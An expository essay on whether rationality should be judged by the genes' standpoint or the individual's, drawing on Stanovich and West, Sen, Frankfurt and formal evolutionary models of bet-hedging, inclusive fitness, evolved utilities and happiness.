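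Stanovich sorts goals by whom they serve. Some serve both the genes and the person, such as crossing a room without bumping into the furniture. Others, such as playing chess or having sex with contraception, serve only the person. A third group serves only the genes. Suppose a husband searches his wife's phone every night. The habit slightly lowers the chance that he will raise another man's child, and so raises his expected number of descendants, but he hates doing it and it is ruining a marriage he values more than anything else.

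Stanovich and West concede that goals shared by the genes and the person are by far the largest group. They ask readers to imagine a graph of behaviours, with benefit to the genes on one axis and benefit to the person on the other, and suppose a correlation of 0.8. They made this figure up for illustration, but it shows how much agreement they expect. They argue only that the exceptions matter and that a technological society produces more of them.

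Many familiar examples of conflict don't fit any of the three groups. Stanovich recommends overriding our taste for fat and sugar. But a man of sixty who finishes the cake against his doctor's advice isn't helping his genes at his own expense, because eating it is unlikely to give him more descendants. His taste is a mismatch: it helped his ancestors to reproduce when food was scarcer, but now it benefits neither him nor his genes. He should leave the cake alone either way, but the difference matters to the theory. The cake example shows that an evolved response can harm a person. The jealous husband's response, if it has the effect we supposed, also helps to spread his genes, even though he fails by his own standard.

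### Two kinds of thinking

Stanovich and West connect this conflict to a common distinction in psychology between fast, automatic, largely unconscious thinking that takes little effort, which they call System 1, and slow, deliberate, demanding thinking, which they call System 2. They conjecture that System 1 is closely tied to what raised our ancestors' chances of reproducing, while System 2 mainly serves the whole person's goals and can override System 1. Part of their evidence is that people with higher test scores more often give answers that conform to logic and probability theory.

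Stanovich and West don't think that overriding System 1 more often is always better. Emotions are mostly System 1 responses, and someone without them would have to calculate the consequences of every possible action. They also mention a study in which people encouraged to analyse their judgments made less effective decisions than people who were left alone.

Evans and Over had already drawn a distinction that sounds similar. Their *rationality 1* means reaching your goals through tacit, automatic processes, as when you catch a ball. Their *rationality 2* means reaching them by following explicit rules for which you have reasons, as when you fill in a tax return. Both are ways for a person to get what she wants, rather than what would help her genes.

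This makes them suspicious of the idea that System 2 sides with the person, since it is then unclear why System 2 evolved. Over and Evans state the puzzle more technically. When selection has strongly favoured a trait, nearly everybody ends up with it, and genetic differences explain little of the remaining variation. For example, if a child doesn't learn to speak well, severe neglect is a likelier cause than an unusual gene. Genetic differences explain much more of the variation in IQ, which suggests that a powerful System 2 may not be an adaptation. Over and Evans themselves think a basic capacity for deliberate thought did help our ancestors to reproduce, by helping them with new problems. The cleverest people may then have shared the benefits so evenly, through culture and technology, that they had no more descendants than their neighbours.

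Stanovich and West reply that System 2 can be an adaptation and still favour the person when the person's interests conflict with the genes'. A flexible mind could have produced more descendants on average while sometimes putting its owner's plans ahead of reproduction. They answer the point about IQ with their imaginary graph, arguing that selection could remove nearly all the variation in how well behaviours serve the genes and still leave variation in how well they serve the person. If the two were linearly related with a correlation of 0.8, 36% of the variance in personal benefit would remain (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). They speculate that genetic differences in intelligence are part of this remaining variance.

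The first part of this reply is convincing, even without the graph. Grasping hands evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but a pianist practising alone is using his hands for the music. The objection is stronger against the neat division of labour between the two systems. Kevin MacDonald and David Geary argue that clever people mostly use their intelligence to pursue the same evolved goals as everyone else, such as social status. Klaus Oberauer discusses one of Stanovich and West's examples, the habit of reading more into a question than its words literally mean. He grants that the habit is adaptive because it helps people understand each other, but it helps the individual for the same reason. He can't see how dropping it would serve the individual against the genes.

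If MacDonald, Geary and Oberauer are right, we can't tell whose interests a response serves by asking how quickly it came to mind. But Stanovich and West's standard still holds, because even a creature with only one kind of thinking could have goals that conflict with the spread of its genes.

### Who is rebelling?

The title of *The Robot's Rebellion* alludes to the end of *The Selfish Gene*, where Dawkins says that people can rebel against their replicators. Stanovich thinks we have to rebel against two kinds of replicator, genes and *memes*. *Meme* is Dawkins's word for an idea, tune or custom that spreads as people copy it from each other. A meme can spread widely while harming the people who carry it, and the standard example is the belief that leads someone to become a suicide bomber.

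But the rebel's own desires also come from genes and culture, a worry Tom Clark raises in a review of Stanovich's book. Even the wish for independence may be inherited from ancestors who won contests for status, and Western culture constantly praises independence. So the rebellion itself may be just another product of genes and memes.

The worry about origins is less serious than it sounds because, as we saw, hunger can come from selection without being a desire to have descendants, and so can a wish to run your own life. The psychologist Susan Blackmore raises a harder problem in her review. Stanovich denies that there is an "I" inside the brain that is aware of everything and in control. Blackmore agrees, and ended her own book about memes with the words "there is no one to rebel". But she then asks why anyone should side with the vehicle. Once we give up the inner self, she says, a person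 might rationally put the whole ecosystem first, or great science and literature, or even human genes.

Stanovich's answer relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug (a first-order desire) and also want not to want it (a second-order desire). The jealous husband is in the same position if he wishes he had no urge to look at the phone. Robert Nozick used the term *rational integration* for bringing the two levels into agreement.

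Stanovich develops the idea in *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008). He treats the search for integration as part of *broad* rationality, in which people assess their goals as well as the means to them. He also distinguishes the ability to step back from a desire from the motive to do so, since someone could be good at questioning her desires but never feel inclined to try.

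On this account, the rebel has no inner self. She is a person with preferences, including preferences about her preferences, who changes some of them in light of others. But the goal of integration doesn't determine which ones she should change. The husband would integrate his preferences either by losing his urge to look at the phone or by deciding that a real man ought to be jealous.

Stanovich discusses a case from Mark Twain's novel that shows the difficulty. Huckleberry Finn wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because his society has taught him that helping is wrong. We admire his quick emotional response and would like him to drop his second-order judgment. Stanovich says that Huck picked up the memes behind his guilt without reflecting on them. That is true, but his affection for Jim didn't come from reflection either. To side with the affection, we have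 to suppose that if Huck thought hard about both, the affection would survive and the guilt would not. This is plausible for Huck but could be false of another boy with the same upbringing.

We could look for a third-order preference to settle the matter, but that preference would have origins of its own. Stanovich accepts that this process never reaches a neutral starting point. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea, who must stand on some planks while they replace others, even though the ones they stand on may be rotten.

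So higher-order preferences don't end the regress, and they can't give anybody a self that owes nothing to genes and culture. But we don't need such a self to distinguish the husband's success from that of his genes. Wherever his preferences came from, he ranks leaving the phone alone above searching it, even though searching it would do more for his inclusive fitness.

Blackmore's alternatives also do little to undermine the individual's standpoint. A person who puts the ecosystem first still has a preference, and from the individual's standpoint, we judge her by how well she serves that preference. She is required to act on her own goals, but they needn't be about herself. Blackmore does show that the phrase "siding with the vehicle" is misleading if it suggests that everyone should aim at a long and happy life.

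Stanovich's standard still faces a difficulty like the one that conflicts among genes caused for evolutionary rationality. If a person's desires conflict and reflection doesn't settle them, there is no single ranking by which to judge her, so the standard can't be used to judge some of her choices until she forms one. She can sometimes do this by giving up a desire, or by working out a compromise and living by it, and the result is then her own view. In contrast, when nuclear genes suppress a mitochondrial gene, the only result is that some variants become more common than others.

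### When a person wants descendants

Some people want descendants more than anything else. Suppose one such person, a farmer, wants as many grandchildren as possible, has thought this over carefully, and would choose the same again. If she has eight children and gives up her other ambitions, she is instrumentally rational, and an evolutionary biologist would approve as well. So serving your genes is a failure only when it defeats something that matters more to you.

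This is consistent with Stanovich's view. The farmer's choice is rational because it serves what she wants, and it happens to be the choice that favours her fitness too. If she decided at thirty to become a sailor instead, having more children would still spread her genes most, but it would now be a mistake by her own standard.

The farmer's wants probably don't match inclusive fitness very closely. Hamilton's rule favours giving up one child of her own so that her sister can raise three more. Someone who wanted to maximise inclusive fitness would agree, because she would care about people according to how closely they were related to her. The farmer would refuse, since she is hoping for grandchildren of her own, not her sister's. She might also be delighted with an adopted grandchild, who adds nothing to her inclusive fitness.

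### Goals and welfare

So far a person's goals and her good have mostly coincided, but the linguist who longed to write her dictionary showed that they can differ. Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools" (1977) explains how economists came to overlook this. If you assume that people always choose what is best for them, you can infer their interests from their choices. For Sen, this makes people selfish by definition, because no choice could then count as going against the chooser's interests.

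Amartya Sen distinguishes *sympathy* from *commitment*. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make you better off too. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. Acting on a commitment can leave you worse off than another act open to you would have.

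Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this was unfair, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen points out that the first boy would indeed have lost nothing if he would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it because good manners required it, and that he would have liked the large one.

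The stakes can be much higher than an apple, as when a nurse volunteers for a ward full of people with a dangerous infection. She wants the ward to stay open, she knows the risks, and none of the patients is related to her. The ward stays open, but she catches the disease and is in pain for the rest of her life. Volunteering was bad for her, even though she got what she wanted and says truthfully that she would do it again.

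A desire theorist might reply that it was good for the nurse, since her strongest desire came true. But if getting what you most want is always best for you, then nobody who succeeds in doing what she most wants can have sacrificed anything. Many desire theorists avoid this result by counting only desires about one's own life, but then the nurse can achieve her goal without being better off.

"The individual's standpoint" therefore covers two standards, as a few of the cases show:

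| Case | Fitness | Own goals | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception, by a couple who want no children | no gain | served | served |
| The jealous husband's searches | served | defeated | harmed |
| A mother who ruins her health for the children she loves | served | served | harmed |
| The nurse | no gain | served | harmed |

The mother is the difficult case for Stanovich. She has done nothing wrong by the standard of her own goals, but her genes have gained and her life has gone worse, so she can look like a victim of her genes. Stanovich and West define rationality by goals, but they often write about the vehicle's "interests", and it isn't always clear which standard they mean.

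Stanovich and West's treatment of bees has the same problem. A honey bee that stings an intruder may die defending her relatives in the hive. They say that such a bee has no interests apart from her genes', because her genes tightly control her behaviour, though a bee with a flexible mind and a general goal of self-preservation might well decline to sting. This is reasonable if interests are flexible goals. But if bees can feel pain, a hedonist would say that pain is bad for the bee whether or not she can make plans, and in that sense she has an interest that her genes do not share.

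Sen's remedy is to use more than one ranking to describe a person. Economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what she ought to do and her actual choices, and someone who saw no difference between these would be the "rational fool" of his title. He suggests that people can also rank their possible rankings, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires. Such reflection may lead some people to drop goals that are making them miserable, but others, like the nurse, keep theirs.

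It seems best, then, to keep "irrational" for people who defeat their own goals, and to say only that the nurse's choice was bad for her. Calling her irrational would imply that she made a mistake, and it is hard to say what the mistake was.

### How much of the quarrel is about words

Kacelnik's three meanings of "rational" suggest a way to reconcile the two views. Perhaps the biologist means B-rationality and Stanovich means rationality in terms of the agent's own goals, and each is right in his own sense. Stanovich and West come close to agreeing when they say that evolutionary and individual rationality are names for what happens when we optimise for the genes or for the person, rather than two types of rationality.

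Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, applies Kacelnik's scheme to a wider debate among theorists of human rationality. The different camps all appeal to plausible facts about evolution but draw contradictory conclusions, which he attributes to shifts in the meaning of "rationality". But the contradictions remain when he rewrites the arguments with a separate label for each meaning. Defenders of the economists' model claim that, in creatures with sophisticated minds, B-rationality brings E-rationality with it. Stanovich claims in later work that the two go together in simpler animals but diverge in humans, because our minds and our world are so complicated. Finding out which claim is right requires studying animals and people.

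In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels, Stich and the philosopher Michael Bishop are more hopeful about a related dispute, over how well people reason. They argue that evolutionary psychologists and the psychologists who catalogue human errors agree about nearly everything once we ignore their more excited statements. In one problem given to participants, a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people should produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone with a positive result has roughly a 2% chance of being ill. Only 18% of a group at Harvard Medical School gave an answer close to this, and 45% said 95%. When Cosmides and Tooby described the problem in terms of numbers of people, 76% of their participants got it right. Both sides can accept both results, since neither believes that people always reason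 well or always badly.

Samuels and colleagues still find some real disagreements, including one about what probability is. Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that, for a strict frequentist, the probability of a single event is meaningless, so no judgment about it can violate the laws of probability. Samuels and colleagues reply that, if so, the right answer to a question about such a probability is "Huh?", and people who give a number are still mistaken.

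This agreement doesn't extend to the dispute between the genes' standpoint and the individual's. A correct answer about a medical test is useful for almost any goal, so the two sides could agree about the test without deciding whose goals count. In *Adaptationism*, Cosmides and Tooby (2021) do take a position, calling the modern goals for which people developed logic and economics "the wrong goals against which to measure human rationality". Using the term "B-rationality" doesn't settle whether they are right.

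The remaining question is partly factual. Stanovich's position holds only if a person's goals and her inclusive fitness sometimes favour different acts. How common and serious those cases are depends on what kinds of minds natural selection tends to produce.

The rest of the case concerns what a person has reason to care about. Suppose a biologist tells the woman who is glad she never had children that she has been B-irrational. She can accept this as a true statement about her descendants and ask why she should mind. She can't say the same to someone who shows her that she has defeated one of her own goals, because she already cares about that goal. A friend who tells her that a different life would have been better for her also gives her something to think about, even if she decides she would do the same again.

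## Mathematical models of what selection builds

Biologists and economists use mathematical models to work out what kinds of minds natural selection tends to produce. The modeller specifies several types of creature, how many offspring each type leaves and how offspring inherit their parents' behaviour, then calculates which type takes over. The calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions, and some of the most instructive results show that changing one assumption changes which type takes over.

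Whether selection produces creatures that act as if they were maximising their number of offspring depends on whether they all face the same risks. If selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, you might expect it to produce such creatures, which would be consistent choosers in the economist's sense.

### Sun and rain

In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) imagine creatures that live for one generation, make one choice, reproduce without mating and die. Suppose each generation is sunny with probability 0.75 and rainy otherwise, and all the creatures get the same weather. A creature that takes action A leaves three offspring in sun and none in rain. Action B has the opposite results. The creatures can't forecast the weather. Each takes A with some probability *f*, and its offspring inherit the same *f*.

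A creature that wants as many offspring as possible should take A, which yields 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring on average, compared with 0.75 for B. But a lineage whose members all take A dies out in the first rainy generation.

To find the lineage that does best, follow a large one through four typical generations, three sunny and one rainy. In sun, only the fraction *f* that took A reproduce, so the lineage multiplies by 3*f*. In rain it multiplies by 3(1 − *f*). Over the four generations it therefore multiplies by

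(3*f*)³ × 3(1 − *f*) = 81*f*³(1 − *f*)

The slope of *f*³(1 − *f*) is *f*²(3 − 4*f*), which is zero at *f* = 0.75. At that value the lineage grows 8.54-fold in four generations, or about 1.71-fold per generation.

| Chance of taking A | Average offspring per creature | Growth over four typical generations | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | × 5.06 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.88 | × 8.54 | 1.71 |
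| 90% | 2.10 | × 5.90 | 1.56 |
| 99% | 2.24 | × 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 2.25 | × 0 | 0 |

A lineage that takes A 99% of the time shrinks, even though its members have more offspring on average than those of the winning lineage. The average is misleading because improbable, very large outcomes raise it. Ten generations after a single ancestor, an always-A lineage has 59,049 members if every generation was sunny, which has a 5.6% chance, and otherwise it is extinct. Its average size is about 3,325, despite a 94.4% chance of extinction.

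The winning lineage survives because some of its members are always prepared for whatever weather comes. If they all acted on the same coin toss, the first wrong toss would kill them all. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes this point while extending the model to lineages of AI systems.

People and animals in laboratories have shown *probability matching*, which means choosing each option as often as it is rewarded. Selection doesn't always favour such mixing, though. If A left three offspring in sun and two in rain, and B the reverse, a lineage that always took A would grow fastest. Selection favours mixing in the original case because each action is disastrous in the wrong weather.

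### When each creature has its own weather

Suppose instead that the creatures live on thousands of separate hillsides, each with its own 75% chance of sun. About three-quarters of a large always-A lineage get sun in every generation, so it grows 2.25-fold, while the lineage that takes A 75% of the time grows only 1.88-fold. Even an always-A lineage of ten would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in a single generation. Ruixun Zhang, who later worked with Brennan and Lo, says in an MIT Sloan article that in this case "nature has already taken care of the hedging for us". Brennan and Lo prove that when risks are independent in this way, selection favours whichever action leaves more offspring on average.

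Creatures like these also use information as a textbook decision-maker would. Suppose clouds come before 80% of rainy generations and 20% of sunny ones. When a creature sees clouds on its own hillside, the chance of rain is 0.2/0.35, or 57%, so B is the better choice. Under a clear sky the chance of sun is 92%, so A is better. A lineage that follows this policy grows 2.4-fold per generation. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* shows more generally that the policy with the highest expected reproductive output is the one a rational agent would follow if it had beliefs and updated them by the rules of probability. The creature needn't have any beliefs, since an insect that inherited the rule "B under clouds, otherwise A" would do just as well.

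So selection produces creatures that consistently maximise their offspring when each faces its risks separately. The puzzle is about shared risks, such as droughts and epidemics.

### Does the coin-tosser make a mistake?

Under shared weather, the winning creature takes B a quarter of the time, although B leaves a third as many offspring on average as the other option. This mixing seems to break expected utility theory, in which tossing a coin between two options is never better than taking the better one. Cooper's *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989) finds that evolved behaviour doesn't always obey classical decision theory. Okasha's *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (2011) argues that evolutionary theory is more closely linked to "non-expected" utility theories, which economists developed for people whose choices break the classical rules.

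Cooper and Kaplan had earlier suggested that the tossing was a form of altruism, since each creature seems to give up some of its own fitness for the population. Alan Grafen, who wanted to make precise the idea of the individual as a maximising agent, rejected this reading and addressed cases like this one in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999). The approach associated with him and Okasha reconciles the tossing with that idea by measuring a creature's offspring relative to the population's average.

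In a population that takes A 75% of the time, the average is 2.25 offspring in sun and 0.75 in rain. The scores are then:

| | Sun (75%) | Rain (25%) | Expected relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 3 / 2.25 = 1.33 | 0 | 0.75 × 1.33 = 1 |
| Action B | 0 | 3 / 0.75 = 4 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 |

By this measure the two actions are equally good, so tossing a weighted coin is no mistake. If only half the population took A, A would score 1.5 and B 0.5. If 90% took it, A would score 0.83 and B 2.5. In both cases the better action brings the population closer to 75% taking A. The measure also gives the right answer for separate hillsides. There the population's average hardly changes from one generation to the next, so relative fitness ranks actions by average offspring.

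The apparent irrationality therefore depends on what we measure. Expected relative fitness shows that a single choice of A is no disadvantage, but it doesn't by itself distinguish the eventual winner from a lineage that is bound to die out. An always-A creature born into the 75% population has an expected relative fitness of exactly 1, like everyone else, yet its lineage will die out, because its descendants' share of the population grows by a third in each sunny generation and falls to zero in the first rainy one.

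The measure also makes a child born in rain count three times as much as one born in sun, only because other creatures have fewer children in rain. A parent who wants a large family has no reason to count children this way. There is a similar dispute in finance over the "Kelly criterion", a rule for maximising long-run growth that uses the same mathematics. Brennan and Lo note the economist Paul Samuelson's objection that the rule is best only for people with one particular attitude to risk. An investor can reasonably want something other than the fastest long-run growth. Lineages that grow more slowly become rare whatever their members want, so we should expect to find coin-tossers, but this gives no individual a reason to become one.

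### Gambles with offspring and gambles with money

Selection should also make creatures cautious when a whole generation shares the same risk. Brennan and Lo compare individuals that always have three offspring with individuals that have an even chance of two or four. Both average three, but over one bad and one good generation the gambling lineage grows by a factor of 2 × 4 = 8, while the safe lineage grows by 3 × 3 = 9. The gamblers would need 4.5 offspring in the good generation to match that. If each individual's risk is independent, both lineages triple each generation in a large population, and caution brings no advantage.

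Some writers have inferred from biology that economists should expect people to be averse to risk. As Schulz (2014) describes in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, they reason that strategies with variable results tend to have lower fitness, so people should dislike variable results if utility follows fitness. One weakness in this argument, which the hillsides example shows, is that the loss of fitness depends largely on how far people share their risks. Another is that people gamble with money rather than offspring.

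Brennan and Lo use a curve that gives the number of offspring a person can raise at each level of wealth. The number is zero below subsistence, and beyond some point more wealth doesn't produce more children, so the curve bends upwards near the bottom and flattens out near the top. Someone who would otherwise starve therefore gains from a long shot, while someone comfortable has little to gain from one and a lot to lose. Brennan and Lo think this may be why people tend to avoid risks with gains and take them with losses, a pattern they call loss aversion.

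Brennan and Lo's example comes from hypothetical questions put to business students at MIT. Most preferred a sure $240,000 to a 25% chance of $1 million, and nearly all preferred a 75% chance of losing $1 million to a sure loss of $750,000. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240,000 and a 75% chance of losing $760,000. The two rejected options together give the same chances of gaining $250,000 or losing $750,000, which is $10,000 better in either case. Brennan and Lo accept that selection can favor a disposition that is bad for an investor, and they mention professional traders who train themselves out of the one shown here.

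### Do evolved organisms maximise inclusive fitness?

In these models a creature's choice affects only its own offspring. When choices also affect relatives, biologists often assume that an animal acts as if it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) examines that assumption in a game simple enough to solve completely.

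Organisms meet in pairs, and each either helps its partner or refuses. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by *c* and increases its partner's by *b*. Helpers are more likely than refusers to meet helpers, and *r* is the difference between the two probabilities. Helpers spread when *rb* > *c*, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

Okasha and Martens then ask what two rational players would do in the same game if each wanted to maximise her own payoff plus *r* times her partner's. (Hamilton's score differs slightly, because it avoids counting the same offspring twice, but it leads to the same choices in this game.) With the figures used earlier for a helper and her sibling (*b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.5), helping raises a player's total by 0.5 whatever her partner does, so she helps. If *rb* were less than *c*, she would refuse. The players' choices match the outcome of selection, so it makes sense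 to describe the evolved organism as maximising inclusive fitness.

This result requires *additive* payoffs, meaning the cost and benefit of helping are the same whatever the partner does. Suppose two helpers get in each other's way, so each ends up with 1.6 instead of 3 − 1 = 2. In a population of almost all helpers, a helper gets 1.6. A rare refuser meets another refuser half the time and gets nothing, and otherwise meets a helper and gets 3, for an average of 1.5. Helpers do better, and with these payoffs selection leads to a population in which everyone helps.

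A player who wants to maximise inclusive fitness makes a different choice. If her partner helps, she scores 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 2.4 by helping. By refusing, she gets 3 and her partner loses 1, for a score of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so she refuses. Two such players would each settle on helping five times in six.

Okasha and Martens show that another quantity, which Grafen proposed in 1979, matches selection in both versions of the game. It is a weighted average of what a player would get if her partner copied her, with weight *r*, and what she gets given what her partner actually does, with weight 1 − *r*. Against a helper, helping scores 1.6 and refusing scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. These are the same numbers as in the population of helpers, because a refuser there has a one-in-two chance of meeting another refuser.

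This goal is peculiar because a player who has it doesn't care about her partner, and considers only her own payoff, calculated as if her partner might copy her. With additive payoffs it leads to the same choices as inclusive fitness, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether an organism values its relatives. With non-additive payoffs, an organism that does exactly what selection favours can fail to maximise inclusive fitness. This is a problem for defining rationality as maximising inclusive fitness, because the definition would count some perfectly adapted behaviour as irrational.

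The general version of Hamilton's rule doesn't help, because in this game its costs and benefits change as helpers become more common. Okasha and Martens point out that it would be trivial to say an organism pursues a goal if its supposed goal could change in this way. They assume that *r* stays fixed and leave open whether Grafen's quantity works in more complicated models.

### When fitness can stand in for utility

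Selection can even make every member of a population less fit in absolute terms. If the pairs in the additive game form at random, *r* is zero and refusers take over. In a population of helpers, each member gets 2, but once refusers have replaced them, everyone gets nothing. Sarkar raises this kind of problem for Grafen's project in *Formal Darwinism*. He says that when a type's success depends on how common it is, selection typically doesn't maximise average fitness, and probably doesn't maximise anything closely related to it. Okasha and Martens are a little more hopeful because they use "maximise" differently, to mean making the best reply to what the other player does.

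According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the claim that natural selection maximises fitness, and thinks that biologists who rely on the claim have to defend it with evidence. A biologist can still show that a particular bird forages about as well as it could, but we can't assume without evidence that a given trait is the best one for its bearer's genes.

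Schulz approaches the question from economics. He divides the supposed link between fitness and utility into the claims that they often rank options the same way and that they play the same role in biology and economics. If both are true, researchers can use results from one science in the other. For example, if shorebirds called red knots balance eating now against learning about other feeding places as a utility-maximiser would, biologists could infer that selection shaped the habit.

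Schulz thinks the claim about rankings is reasonable within limits. Animals that prefer what is good for their fitness will tend to do it, and if offspring inherit the preference, it should spread. Human culture weakens this link, because people also pick up preferences for things that are merely popular or entertaining. Birch, reviewing the anthology *Evolution and Rationality*, cites Kim Sterelny's chapter for the point that fitness and utility were mostly well aligned in the small societies of the Pleistocene but have often been badly misaligned since. In the same anthology, Claire El Mouden and colleagues argue that an alien biologist would still describe humans as striving imperfectly to maximise inclusive fitness. Birch objects that they treat culture as a mere mechanism that can interfere with this goal, so no counterexample could count against their view.

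Schulz has more serious doubts about the claim that fitness and utility play the same role. Selection improves a trait by small steps, whereas the ideal economic chooser compares all the options at once. Suppose birds with beaks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 centimetres leave 3, 5, 2, 4 and 8 offspring respectively. The ideal chooser would pick the 5-centimetre beak, but a population with 2-centimetre beaks may stay at that length because birds with slightly shorter or longer beaks leave fewer offspring.

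Schulz uses two examples to show that the processes can differ in an important way even when they end up in the same place. Prairie dogs face extreme changes in temperature, and instead of evolving more resistant bodies they live in tunnels. Biologists call this *niche construction*. People sometimes do something that looks similar when they change what they want to match what they have, and philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. For example, a woman who can't get into university may come to believe that she never wanted to go. The prairie dogs make their bodies fitter by changing their environment, while the woman makes her situation score higher by changing her preferences. Biologists see nothing wrong in principle with the tunnels, but most economists and philosophers are suspicious of the woman's new preference.

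They have good reason to be. Tunnels can raise a prairie dog's fitness, just as thicker fur can. But we use the woman's preferences to judge how well she has done, and she has changed them without getting any of what she used to want. Fitness can stand in for utility when we want to predict an animal's behavior in conditions like those in which its preferences evolved, but it is a poor substitute when we want to know whether someone has succeeded by her own standards.

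### Why selection gives animals other goals

Animals don't seem to work by having the goal of leaving descendants and using their intelligence to pursue it. Economists have tried to explain why, since this might seem the simplest design if selection favours the creature that leaves the most descendants.

The economist Arthur Robson's influential paper *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) assumes that animals keep meeting new gambles whose possible outcomes are familiar. An animal arriving in a new valley doesn't know how often each kind of tree will have nuts, but its ancestors ate nuts for thousands of generations. Selection can therefore match the animal's liking for an outcome to the number of offspring that outcome usually supports, even though it can't prepare the animal for every valley. In Brennan and Lo's summary, the animal explores early on and uses its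 utilities to decide when to settle on one option.

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a day with no nuts supports 0 offspring, a day with one handful supports 1 and a day with two handfuls supports 1.5. In one valley, oaks always provide one handful, while hazels provide two handfuls half the time and otherwise none. The oaks are worth 1 and the hazels 0.75, so an animal whose liking for nuts follows these values will learn to prefer oaks. In the next valley, the hazels provide two handfuls on four days out of five, which makes them worth 1.2, and the same animal learns to prefer hazels. A rule such as "go to the oaks" would fail in the second valley. Learning from the number of offspring would also fail, because an animal could count them only when it was too late to choose a different tree.

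The animal in Robson's model wants nuts rather than descendants, but the same tree is best for both its goal and its fitness as long as nuts support as many offspring as they used to. The model explains why animals have utilities for outcomes, but leaves open why an intelligent animal that can work out how nuts affect its offspring should need to like nuts for their own sake.

In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argue that selection gives agents desires for intermediate things such as food because agents don't fully understand how their actions affect their reproduction. If an agent started with a correct understanding and drew the right conclusions from what it saw, selection could give it a utility for descendants alone and leave everything else to its judgment.

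Suppose that eating fat when it is available raises a woman's expected number of descendants by 0.02, but the effect is too small for her to notice, so she estimates it at zero. If she wanted only descendants, she wouldn't bother with the fat. A craving worth 0.02 corrects the mistake. She can still use what she knows about a particular meal, which selection couldn't have built in. If the meal smells rotten and she thinks eating it would lower her expected number of descendants by 0.05, the craving and the expected harm add up to −0.03, and she leaves it.

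Samuelson and Swinkels use the same framework to explain why people's desires can depend on tempting options that they don't take. The more important consequence for the dispute over rationality is that desires can persist when conditions change. If fat becomes so plentiful that eating more of it reduces her expected descendants, the craving still adds 0.02. Learning the facts doesn't remove it, just as understanding contraception doesn't remove a liking for sex. These models therefore support Stanovich and West's view that general goals can diverge from reproduction, and they give a reason why such goals would have served our ancestors better than a desire only for descendants.

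### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Robson's animal can assign any value to any number of nuts and always tell which of two values is higher. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker's *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) considers what selection would favour if feelings were less precise. In their model, a person chooses among several ways of producing something that helps her to reproduce, such as food. Each has an average yield, but luck can raise or lower the actual yield. She chooses the one that will make her happiest on average. Rayo and Becker treat evolution as if it were a designer whose only aim is a high yield and who chooses how happy each yield will make the person, much as engineers choose rewards for artificial agents.

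The designer faces two limits. Happiness has a minimum and a maximum, which we can call 0 and 1. The person also can't distinguish options whose average happiness differs by less than a small amount, ε, so she picks among those at random. Without these limits the problem would be easy, because any scale on which happiness rose in proportion to food would lead her to the best option.

Let *m* be the best average yield available, and *m* − δ the worst average yield that she can't distinguish from it. The designer wants δ to be as small as possible, which means making the difference in happiness between good and slightly worse options as large as possible. We can work out the best scale by considering each possible yield separately:

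- If a yield is more likely under the best option than under the worse one, it should bring as much happiness as possible, namely 1. This raises the best option's average by more than the other's.
- If a yield is more likely under the worse option, it should bring no happiness, for the same reason.

When luck follows a bell curve, yields above the halfway point, *m* − δ/2, are more likely under the best option, and yields below it are more likely under the worse one. The best scale is therefore a step, with happiness 0 below that point and 1 above it. The step gets closer to *m* as ε gets smaller.

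Suppose a forager's best method yields 100 kilos a month on average, with a standard deviation of 10 kilos due to luck, and the smallest difference in average happiness she can detect, ε, is 0.02. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 at no food to 1 at 200 kilos, each kilo would add 0.005, and methods up to 4 kilos apart would feel the same to her. If her happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 near 100 kilos, each extra kilo of average yield would raise her chance of reaching the higher level, and so her average happiness, by about 0.04. She could then detect a difference of about half a kilo.

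Now suppose the valley becomes richer and the best method yields 150 kilos. If the step stays at 100, she clears it almost every month with the best method, but also with one that averages 140, so she has no reason to prefer the better one. The step has to move up to about 150 to guide her choices. When it does, she clears it about half the time, as she did before the valley improved. Her average happiness rises for a while, then falls back to about 0.5.

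This is habituation, and in the model it isn't a defect. A scale that works well near one level of success works badly far above or below it, so the step has to move with what is achievable. Selection can't set the right level in advance for every environment, so Rayo and Becker let the benchmark depend on evidence about what the person could achieve, including her own past results and those of her peers. Someone can therefore become less happy merely because her neighbours did well.

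Real moods aren't all or nothing, but the argument requires only that happiness should be most sensitive near the best achievable result. Its assumption about motivation is more questionable. Rayo and Becker's forager always chooses what makes her happiest, so her goals can't differ from her welfare as a hedonist defines it. The model therefore doesn't describe the nurse who knowingly volunteered for the infectious ward.

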